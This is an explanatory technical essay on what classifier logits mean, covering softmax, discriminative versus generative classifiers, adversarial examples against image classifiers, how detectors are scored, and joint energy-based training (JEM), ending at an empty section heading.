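# Do classifier logits mean anything, and can they reveal adversarial examples?

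## Logits, two kinds of classifier, and the detection of adversarial examples

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list (cat, dog, lorry and so on). It first computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into a probability for each class. The probabilities are easy to interpret, but it is less clear whether the logits are only a step in the arithmetic or also carry information about the input that the probabilities lose. This matters for machine-learning security because a person can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering the image very slightly, and some researchers have hoped to detect such images by their abnormal logits.

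### From logits to probabilities

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, describe the usual set-up as a function that maps each input $x$ to $K$ real numbers, one for each of $K$ classes. Call these logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. They can be negative or positive and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

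$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits (2, 0, −1). Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to about 8.76, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The difference between two logits is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. The first two logits differ by 2, so the first class is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the second.

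A classifier learns to produce its logits by training on labelled examples. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.17 if the first class is correct and about 3.17 if the third is. The loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss over the training set. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a network trained this way as representing a distribution of the label given the input.

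### Discriminative and generative classifiers

That makes it a discriminative classifier, a model trained only to give the probability of each label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier models the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and infers the label from that.

Suppose the task is to tell lemons from grapefruit by weight. A discriminative classifier learns how the odds shift as the weight goes up, and in effect where the crossover lies. A generative classifier learns two distributions, the weights of lemons and the weights of grapefruit, and asks under which of them the fruit on the scale is more likely. The working backwards uses Bayes' rule:

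$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{k} p(x \mid k)\, p(k)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of class $y$ before anyone has looked at the input. The denominator $p(x)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives the input whatever its class. (For continuous inputs such as weights or pixel brightness these are densities, so they can exceed 1 and their logarithms can be positive.)

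A generative classifier has logits too. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, write Bayes' rule as a softmax over the quantities $\log p(x, y)$, where $p(x, y) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ is the joint density of the input and the class. Exponentiating one of these logits gives the numerator of Bayes' rule, and the softmax's denominator is $p(x)$, so the two formulas are equivalent. We call such a logit a generative class score, though real models often provide only an estimate of it. When all classes are equally common, as Li and colleagues assume, $\log p(x, y)$ and $\log p(x \mid y)$ differ by a constant and rank inputs identically.

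Generative class scores of (−98, −100, −101) would give exactly the same probabilities as the earlier example, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Nobody could tell from the probabilities alone which kind of classifier had produced them.

The generative approach is harder because it requires a model of everything a picture of a cat might look like, while the discriminative approach requires only what separates cats from the alternatives. Naive Bayes, the best-known generative classifier, simplifies the problem by assuming that the input's features are independent of each other given the class. That assumption is plainly false for pixels, and Li and colleagues note that such classical methods do poorly on natural images. Deep generative models, which use neural networks to represent $p(x \mid y)$, can drop the assumption, but they had not caught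 up by 2019, when Grathwohl and colleagues described generative models as far behind the best discriminative ones at classification.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for the smallest change to an image that would move it into a chosen wrong class. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image.

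The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits. The digits became hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced a small network's accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of how this can happen. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel is shifted by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the logit rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a shift of 0.1 (numbers chosen for illustration), the rise is about 3.9. In the three-class example, that would lift the second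 logit from 0 to well past the leading value of 2. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

Experiments need a limit on how much an adversary may change, or the "altered cat" could simply be a photograph of a dog. The limit is usually written $\epsilon$, and two ways of measuring the change are common:

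- The maximum norm ($L_\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The Euclidean norm ($L_2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Shifting each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. So a value of $\epsilon$ means little without the norm and the pixel scale, and neither norm reliably measures what a person would notice.

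Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. ImageNet, in its usual form, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. How noticeable a change is depends on the images. An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 would be conspicuous in a photograph, but it leaves an MNIST digit easy to read because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank.

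The literature also has its standard ways of producing adversarial examples for a test:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues put forward in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the $\epsilon$ limit after each one.
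- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), treats the task as an optimisation problem that trades the size of the change against success in fooling the classifier.

FGSM is fast and weak. PGD remains the usual benchmark, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

In an early experiment on MNIST with $\epsilon$ at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4 percent of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in those wrong answers. Distrusting the classifier only when its top probability was low would have missed most of these errors, which explains why researchers looked beyond the class probabilities.

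The problem extends beyond benchmarks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists altered stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed-limit signs, and altered inputs that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

### Detectors and how to score them

One response to adversarial examples is to build a classifier that labels altered inputs correctly. Another is to let the classifier make mistakes and add a separate detector that flags suspicious inputs. Work on detectors continues; *GraphRectify* (2026), for instance, is about transferring them from one neural network to another.

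The detectors discussed here compute from each input a statistic, which is a single number such as a logit or an estimate of $-\log p(x)$. They flag the input if the statistic falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean (unaltered) inputs that it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both, so choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against missed adversarial examples. Li and colleagues report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Finding that threshold takes only clean data, because it is the value that flags the 5 percent of a large clean sample whose statistics look most suspicious.

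A false positive rate of 5% is a reasonable convention for comparing detection methods, but it could produce too many false alarms in practice. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial and the detector catches 9 of them, it also flags about 500 clean ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged inputs is adversarial.

A second problem with the detection rate is that it counts only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. Suppose 100 altered images all fool one classifier, and its detector catches 95 percent of them, so 5 get through. If only 30 of the 100 fool another classifier, and its detector catches 90 percent of those, 3 get through. The second system lets fewer through despite its lower detection rate. Reports of a detection rate should therefore include the classifier's accuracy on altered inputs.

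Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies across all possible values. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean input. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the statistic tends to rank clean inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

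Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. A detector that perfectly separates half of the adversarial examples from clean inputs, but cannot distinguish the other half from them, has an AUROC of 0.75 and catches about 52 percent of adversarial examples at a 5 percent false-positive rate. A detector whose scores for clean and adversarial inputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width can have the same AUROC but catch only about 24 percent at that false-positive rate.

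### What the adversary knows

All of these numbers depend on how the experimenters made the adversarial examples. In a detector-unaware test, they design the examples to fool only the classifier, then measure whether the detector flags them. In a detector-aware test, they use their knowledge of the detector to design examples to fool both the classifier and the detector.

This distinction is separate from the one between "white-box" and "black-box" tests, which concerns how much the adversary knows about the classifier. In a white-box test the adversary knows the classifier completely, including its weights. Such a test can still be detector-unaware, so it is not necessarily the worst case. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments this way, and ran a separate test that targeted the classifier and the detector together.

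Defensive distillation, a defence with no detector, illustrates how large the gap between the two kinds of test can be. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then devised stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. The 0.5 percent figure was accurate for the older attacks but almost useless as a measure of security. A detector-unaware result needs the same caution. It can show that a statistic differs between clean inputs and one batch of adversarial examples, but not whether it would still differ if an attacker tried to keep it normal.

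### The dispute over what logits mean

Li and colleagues argued that the logits of a generative classifier have a clear meaning that those of a discriminative classifier lack, because each one estimates the joint log-probability of the input and a class. An unusually low logit, they argued, can therefore expose an adversarial example. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed instead that the logits of any ordinary classifier can be read as defining an unnormalised density over inputs, and hence an energy, the negative logarithm of that density. If ordinary logits do carry information about the input itself, a detector can use the classifier already in place; otherwise, its designer must build and train a generative model good enough to supply that information.

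## What the logits of a discriminative classifier mean

Li and colleagues wrote that it is "unclear" whether the logits of discriminative classifiers have "a semantic meaning". They did not define the phrase, and it could cover at least three properties:

- The data distribution fixes the number. Two people who train different networks on plentiful data from the same source, and who both succeed, get the same value for the same input.
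- The number has a probabilistic reading: some formula equates it with the probability or density of a stated event, or with the logarithm of one.
- The number tracks a feature that a person can interpret, such as the presence of whiskers.

A number can have one of these properties without the others. If a network learns to predict tomorrow's temperature by minimising squared error, the data determine its outputs (the average temperature after a day like today), but those outputs aren't probabilities. Conversely, anyone can exponentiate a score and call the result an unnormalised density, whether or not it is related to the data.

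Li and colleagues interpret a generative classifier's logit as $\log p(x, y)$. Their argument for detection relies on the model's joint density closely approximating the true one, so the data determine the logit's value. The logit has this meaning whether or not a person could recognise a feature in it. For a discriminative classifier, we therefore need to ask whether successful training drives each logit towards some quantity that the data define.

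### What cross-entropy training fixes

Suppose that 70 percent of images exactly like a given image are cats and the rest are dogs. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 has an expected cross-entropy loss of about 0.61 on such images. If it gives 0.9 instead, the expected loss rises to about 0.76, because the loss on each dog image becomes much larger. More generally, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is lowest if and only if the classifier's probabilities equal the true $p(y \mid x)$.

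Now take a classifier that has reached this minimum. The logarithm of the softmax formula, rearranged, gives

$$z_y(x) = \log p(y \mid x) + c(x), \qquad c(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k(x))$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every class, and the loss doesn't constrain it. Adding a number $\lambda$ to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^\lambda$, which then cancels from the numerator and denominator, as *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves. Since $\lambda$ can differ from one input to the next, $c(x)$ can be any function of the input.

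The logits (102, 100, 99) give the same probabilities as (2, 0, −1), but the offset is about 102.17 instead of 2.17. A logit of 102 for "cat" is therefore exactly as strong evidence here as a logit of 2. Adding a thousand times the brightness of the top-left pixel to every logit of a trained classifier would not change its accuracy, its loss or its probabilities.

Subtracting one logit from another removes the offset, so the log-odds have an exact meaning in the sense under dispute, because they have a probabilistic interpretation and the data determine their value. The data do not determine the value of a single logit. For an input with $K$ logits, they determine only $K - 1$ independent differences, which leaves one degree of freedom.

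By Bayes' rule, the log-odds also equal $\log p(x \mid a) - \log p(x \mid b)$ plus a constant that depends on how common the two classes are. So a discriminative classifier learns only the ratio of the input's densities under the two classes, not the densities themselves. For example, a fruit that weighs three kilograms is extremely improbable as either a lemon or a grapefruit. The ratio may still favour grapefruit by a large factor, and we can't tell from it how improbable both options were.

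A programmer can remove this freedom by convention, either by subtracting $c(x)$ from every logit, which leaves $\log p(y \mid x)$, by subtracting the average logit, or by shifting all the logits so that one class's is zero. The resulting numbers have exact meanings, but they are functions of the class probabilities and so hold no information that the probabilities lack. Any further information about an input in the raw logits has to come from $c(x)$. Grathwohl and colleagues use this "extra degree of freedom" in their energy-based reading, but they have to train it separately for that purpose.

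### What sets the offset in practice

The argument so far concerns what the loss permits. But a trained network has a specific offset for each input, which raises the question of what determines that offset.

In most networks the last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, and its logit is $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$. (Each class often has an added constant too, which behaves the same way.) The average logit is then $\bar{w} \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the class weight vectors. If training doesn't change $\bar{w}$, the average logit can change very little.

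Ordinary gradient descent does leave $\bar{w}$ unchanged. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. For the logits (2, 0, −1), with the first class correct, the gradients are about −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. They always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient for each weight vector $w_k$ is the gradient for its logit times $\phi(x)$, so these also sum to zero over the classes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, make this argument for language models, which are classifiers whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). They conclude that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with or without momentum, never moves $\bar{w}$ from its starting value.

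The starting weights are usually small random numbers centred on zero. The average of the $K$ classes' weight vectors is typically shorter than a single weight vector by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, about 3 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand. If the average logit were exactly zero, $c(x)$ would equal minus the average of the $K$ log-probabilities, and the class probabilities would determine every logit. A network trained by plain gradient descent comes close to this, so its individual logits are determinate but add almost no information to the class probabilities.

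Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, brings them closer still. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) treat the fixed sum of the weight vectors as a conservation law, like those that follow from symmetries in physics, and show that weight decay makes the sum decay exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.005 and no momentum, the sum halves about every 1,400 steps. They tracked these sums while training VGG-16, an image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The measured curves almost perfectly matched predictions that used only the starting weights and the training settings, not the images. When they set the momentum very high, the sums oscillated, as the theory predicted.

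Many networks use Adam instead, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. The gradients still sum to zero over classes, but the updates need not. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With one correct class out of three, one logit goes up and the other two each go down by the same amount, so the average falls. Later, a class that has not appeared recently has had only small gradients, so Adam magnifies the downward updates its logit still receives.

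The resulting drift can be large. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained language models of 125 to 760 million parameters and found that the average output vector was 63 to 82 percent as long as a typical individual one. Under their modified Adam, which uses the same divisor for every token, it was 1 to 3 percent as long. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, trained one small language model on synthetic data with several optimisers and recorded the average logit on held-out text:

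| Optimiser | Average logit | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.00 | 3.467 |
| Coupled Adam (shared divisor) | 0.00 | 3.499 |
| AMSGrad (a variant of Adam) | −5.25 | 3.500 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | −16.04 | 3.558 |
| Adam | −46.83 | 3.603 |

The clearest comparison is between Coupled Adam and AMSGrad. The two models fit the data equally well, to within 0.001, yet their average logits differ by more than 5. Someone who took those logits as a measure of how unusual the input is would conclude that ordinary text is far more unusual for the second model than for the first. Kar's model is tiny and the preprint is recent, but the point follows from algebra that several groups have derived and that holds for networks of any size.

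The same ambiguity can turn up within one set of image experiments. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained their MNIST network with Adam and their CIFAR-10 network with SGD and momentum. The average logit was free to drift in the MNIST network but not in the CIFAR-10 network because of the choice of optimizer, not the images.

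Engineers care about the offset because computers store large numbers less precisely. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The leading class should get a probability of 0.142, but if 128.5 is rounded to 128, it gets 0.091. Errors like this can disrupt the training of a language model. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that output logits grow more at higher learning rates and over longer runs, and suggests Adam's drift as a possible cause.

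The value of the offset is an engineering decision. A common way to control it is the z-loss, which adds a small multiple of $c(x)^2$ to the training loss. This pulls the offset towards zero, where each logit would equal $\log p(y \mid x)$. Another way is to subtract $\bar{w}$ from every class's weight vector after each step. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that this subtraction changes the z-loss but not the cross-entropy.

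The offset may still carry information about the input. Under Adam, the average logit is $\bar{w} \cdot \phi(x)$, which varies with the input. It might be lower for strange inputs than for normal ones, but ordinary classifier training gives no reason to expect this.

### What a large maximum logit reflects

The largest logit partly reflects how strongly the input resembles its predicted class, but it mostly reflects how that class compares with the others. The largest logit minus the average logit equals the average of its leads over all $K$ classes, counting its lead over itself as zero. For logits (2, 0, −1), the leads are 0, 2 and 3, which average 1.67, and 2 is 1.67 above the average logit of 0.33. The largest logit is therefore an average of log-odds plus the average logit, and the value of the average logit depends on the optimiser, as described above.

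Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, write the log-odds between classes $z$ and $y$ as $(w_z - w_y) \cdot \phi(x)$. The log-odds can be large because the feature vector $\phi(x)$ is long, because it points in the direction that separates the two classes, or both. Doubling the length of $\phi(x)$ without changing its direction doubles every logit. For example, the logits (2, 0, −1) become (4, 0, −2), and the top probability rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Lengthening the feature vector therefore makes the classifier more confident in the class that the vector's direction already favors.

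An adversary can use the same arithmetic. Roth and colleagues show that the most efficient way to change the features so that the network predicts class $z$ instead of the true class $y$ is to move them along $w_z - w_y$. This raises the logit of $z$ relative to that of $y$, and the logit of $z$ never has to be low. A large maximum logit is therefore evidence that the network prefers one class by a wide margin, but much weaker evidence that the input is a normal member of that class.

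### Log-odds in trained networks

The exact meaning of the log-odds depends on successful training, and real networks train on finite data. Guo and colleagues studied whether networks are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a small five-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

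Guo and colleagues start their explanation at the point where a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly. The loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident. Doubling the logits from (2, 0, −1) to (4, 0, −2), for example, cuts the loss on a correctly classified image from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing the decision. Meanwhile, the loss on test images may rise even as accuracy improves. In one run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the network was overfitting the loss. Networks trained with less weight decay were also worse calibrated, though they did not claim that one caused the other.

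They also found that temperature scaling, a very simple correction, works on most datasets. It divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This also divides every log-odds by $T$, so a fitted $T$ of 2 means the network's log-odds were roughly twice as large as the evidence justified. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predictions stay the same.

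These findings date from 2017, and later results are more mixed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which vision transformers, a type of image network, were better calibrated than earlier convolutional networks, at least on familiar kinds of data. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks that classified brain scans were slightly underconfident. Temperature scaling, with an average fitted temperature of 0.62, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 0.07 to below 0.02 for one network and to 0.02 for the other.

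Overconfidence can still be severe. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, raw log-odds of 9 correspond to corrected odds of about 2.7 to 1, instead of the nominal odds of about 8,100 to 1. Dividing the log-odds by the fitted temperature reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and left the ranking of items by confidence unchanged. Such a ranking is often informative even when the raw values are badly off. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), predictions with higher confidence tended to be more accurate even before calibration.

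Calibration is also an average over many inputs, so a good score doesn't show that a classifier's confidence is informative about any particular one. A classifier that answered "cat, 0.5" to every image would be perfectly calibrated on a collection that is half cats. The score also depends on the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume one correct label per input, so they match confidence to how often predictions agree with that label. If seven annotators in ten say "cat" and three say "dog", the recorded label is just "cat", and the disagreement is lost before anyone fits a temperature.

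The optimiser can also distort log-odds. Kar found that Adam, in the setting where the drift was −46.83, gave rare tokens about a fifteenth (geometric mean) of the probability their frequency warranted. Lengthening Adam's memory of past gradients nearly eliminated this bias. Unlike the common offset, the bias changes the probabilities, and subtracting the average weight vector doesn't remove it. We don't yet know whether it matters in large language models.

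### Log-odds far from the training data

All of these errors arise on data similar to the training data. The problem is worse for inputs that the data distribution never produces. The loss is an average over that distribution, so it doesn't constrain the logits for such inputs. These inputs also have no true $p(y \mid x)$ for the log-odds to match. Li and colleagues themselves define the correct label only for inputs that the data distribution can produce.

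In the networks that Hein and colleagues analysed, the architecture determines the logits there instead. These are ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Because there are only finitely many regions, a path that moves outwards from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls away from the others. If its logit gains 0.2 on the runner-up per unit of distance, it gains 10 over 50 units. If the two logits started level, the odds would then be about 22,000 to 1 in favour of that class.

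Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, and that the top probability tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which they consider nearly certain in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling can't prevent it, because dividing the logits by $T$ only means that the path has to go $T$ times as far.

A different architecture can produce the opposite behaviour, even with the same training data and loss. Hein and colleagues also considered radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and so are the class probabilities.

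When a classifier is highly confident far from its training data, the log-odds may not be at fault. Hein and colleagues treat such confidence as a defect because a classifier should be unsure about things it has never seen, which is the right requirement for a self-driving car. But suppose the weights of lemons and grapefruit follow bell curves of equal width. Bayes' rule then gives log-odds that rise linearly with weight, so even a perfect generative classifier would be almost certain that a 30-kilogram pumpkin is a grapefruit, given that it must be one or the other. The generative classifier would also give the pumpkin a tiny $p(x)$, which a discriminative classifier doesn't compute.

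The theorem needs unbounded inputs, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly apply to images, including adversarial ones. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, though networks do give confident labels to some images of noise. To reduce this confidence, they made noise images half of each training batch and trained the network towards equal probabilities on them. This wasn't enough, because the network still made confident predictions on slightly altered versions of the noise. They therefore searched around each noise image for the nearby point where the network was most confident, and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise, on photographs from unrelated collections, and in some cases on adversarial examples.

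## Reading a classifier's logits as energies

The common offset of a discriminative classifier's logits is arbitrary as long as only the class probabilities matter. Grathwohl and colleagues define it as the log-density of the input, up to a constant. If this definition holds up, ordinary logits have the same meaning as generative class scores, and the contrast Li and colleagues drew between discriminative and generative classifiers disappears.

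### From logits to a density

Any density that is positive everywhere can take the form $\exp(-E(x))/Z$, where $E(x)$ is the energy and the constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues apply this form to the joint density of input and class, and set the energy of each pair to minus the logit:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{\exp(z_y(x))}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a sum over all classes and an integral over all possible inputs. Adding up the joint density over the classes gives the marginal likelihood:

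$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_{k} \exp(z_k(x))}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = c(x) - \log Z$$

So the energy of an input is $E(x) = -c(x)$, minus the offset. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels $Z$ and gives the softmax, so the new definition agrees with the network's existing class probabilities. The definition also fixes the one degree of freedom that the log-odds leave open.

The logits (2, 0, −1) and (102, 100, 99) give the same probabilities, but their energies are −2.17 and −102.17. Under the definition, an input with the second set of logits is $e^{100}$ times as dense as one with the first. The only unknown is $\log Z$, which is the same for every input to a given network. Energies can therefore rank two inputs to the same network, but they can't give the density of either one, and comparing energies between networks is meaningless.

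### What cross-entropy leaves open

The definition applies to any network, even an untrained one with random weights. In this sense, Grathwohl and colleagues are right that a generative model is "hidden within every standard discriminative model", though the generative model may be terrible.

In the earlier example, we added a thousand times the brightness of the top-left pixel to every logit. Under the new implied density, an image with a white top-left corner is roughly $e^{1000}$ times as likely as the same image with a black one. The original and modified classifiers can't both be right about how images are distributed, yet they have the same cross-entropy loss.

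The ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analysed are a less contrived example. Far from the data, the gap between their largest logit and the others grows steadily. If the average logit stays near zero, as it does after plain gradient descent, the largest logit must grow without limit, so the implied density rises exponentially as the input moves farther from the data. Images are bounded, but with unbounded inputs $Z$ would be infinite and the density would not exist.

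### Training the density

To make the implied density match the data, Grathwohl and colleagues train the network to maximise $\log p(x, y)$, which splits into $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$. Maximising the first term is the same as minimising cross-entropy. The second term depends on the logits only through $c(x)$ and $Z$, so it acts on the number that cross-entropy ignores. They call the network a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

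The difficulty is $Z$, an integral over every possible image that nobody can compute. Its gradient is easier to approximate. Differentiating $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$ with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial \theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $x'$ is an image drawn from the model's own density. Each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates. When the two have the same distribution, the two effects cancel on average. In the top-left-pixel example, nearly every generated image would have a white corner while most real images would not, so training would remove the spurious term.

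With exact sampling, enough data and a flexible enough network, each logit would equal $\log p(x, y)$ plus the constant $\log Z$. Li and colleagues reserve this meaning for generative classifiers. The network's architecture can stay the same, so the training objective determines whether a logit is meaningful or arbitrary.

But exact sampling is infeasible, so Grathwohl and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD starts from an image and repeatedly changes it slightly to lower its energy, adding a little random noise each time. In theory, the samples become exact after infinitely many steps if the step and noise sizes are matched. Grathwohl and colleagues ran only 20 steps per training iteration, with much less noise than the theory requires. To save time, they continued from a store of 10,000 earlier samples, restarting from pure noise 5 percent of the time.

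Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as a whole iteration of ordinary training. The paper claims "little overhead" in its abstract, but its discussion of related work describes this kind of training as orders of magnitude slower than training a classifier. Training without the stored samples needed at least 80 steps per iteration and still eventually diverged. With stored samples, a single sample of unusually high energy could produce gradients large enough to ruin a run. The researchers regularly had to restart with a lower learning rate, more sampling steps or a different random seed.

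It is also hard to check whether the density is any good, since nobody can compute the likelihoods. They looked at samples instead. Recently started samples were almost always frogs and old ones were almost always cars, which is hard to reconcile with correct sampling.

### What joint training achieved

Joint training reduced accuracy only slightly. JEM classified 92.9 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.6 percent for the same architecture trained only as a classifier. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 72.2 and 74.2 percent. The best of the other hybrid models in the comparison reached 70.3 percent on CIFAR-10. JEM was also almost perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-100, while the ordinary classifier was badly overconfident.

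Outlier detection tests the energy reading more directly, because the new quantity, $\log p(x)$, can serve as the detector's statistic. Grathwohl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used AUROC to measure how well several statistics separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100, CelebA (faces), and blends of CIFAR-10 images.

| Statistic | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blends |
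|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability, ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Top class probability, JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| $\log p(x)$, JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gradient of $\log p(x)$, JEM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

JEM's $\log p(x)$ did far better on SVHN than the density from the generative model Glow, which scored 0.05. But it scored lower than JEM's top class probability on all four collections, and lower than the ordinary classifier's on three. The last row uses the length of the gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the image, on the theory that a typical image lies in a broad region of high density and not on a narrow spike. This also worked better than $\log p(x)$, so the quantity that joint training was supposed to make meaningful was the weakest of JEM's three detectors. The cause could be the rough sampling, the known weaknesses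 of likelihood as a measure, or both.

Joint training also made the classifier somewhat harder to fool. Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM with white-box PGD on 300 images, with and without 1 or 10 SGLD steps that moved the input towards higher density before classification. JEM was more robust than the ordinary classifier even without those steps, and more robust still with them. For many values of $\epsilon$, it was still less robust than networks that used adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a classifier on new adversarial examples made at each step.

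*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a later comparison. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 0.06 percent for a standard classifier, 7.28 percent for JEM and 55.08 percent for an adversarially trained network. The paper's own method, which adds adversarial examples to joint training, scored 66.12 percent. The paper also reports that this method scored 68.76 percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks that normally lowers accuracy further than PGD does. That higher score is odd enough to need independent confirmation.

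### Energy scores from ordinary classifiers

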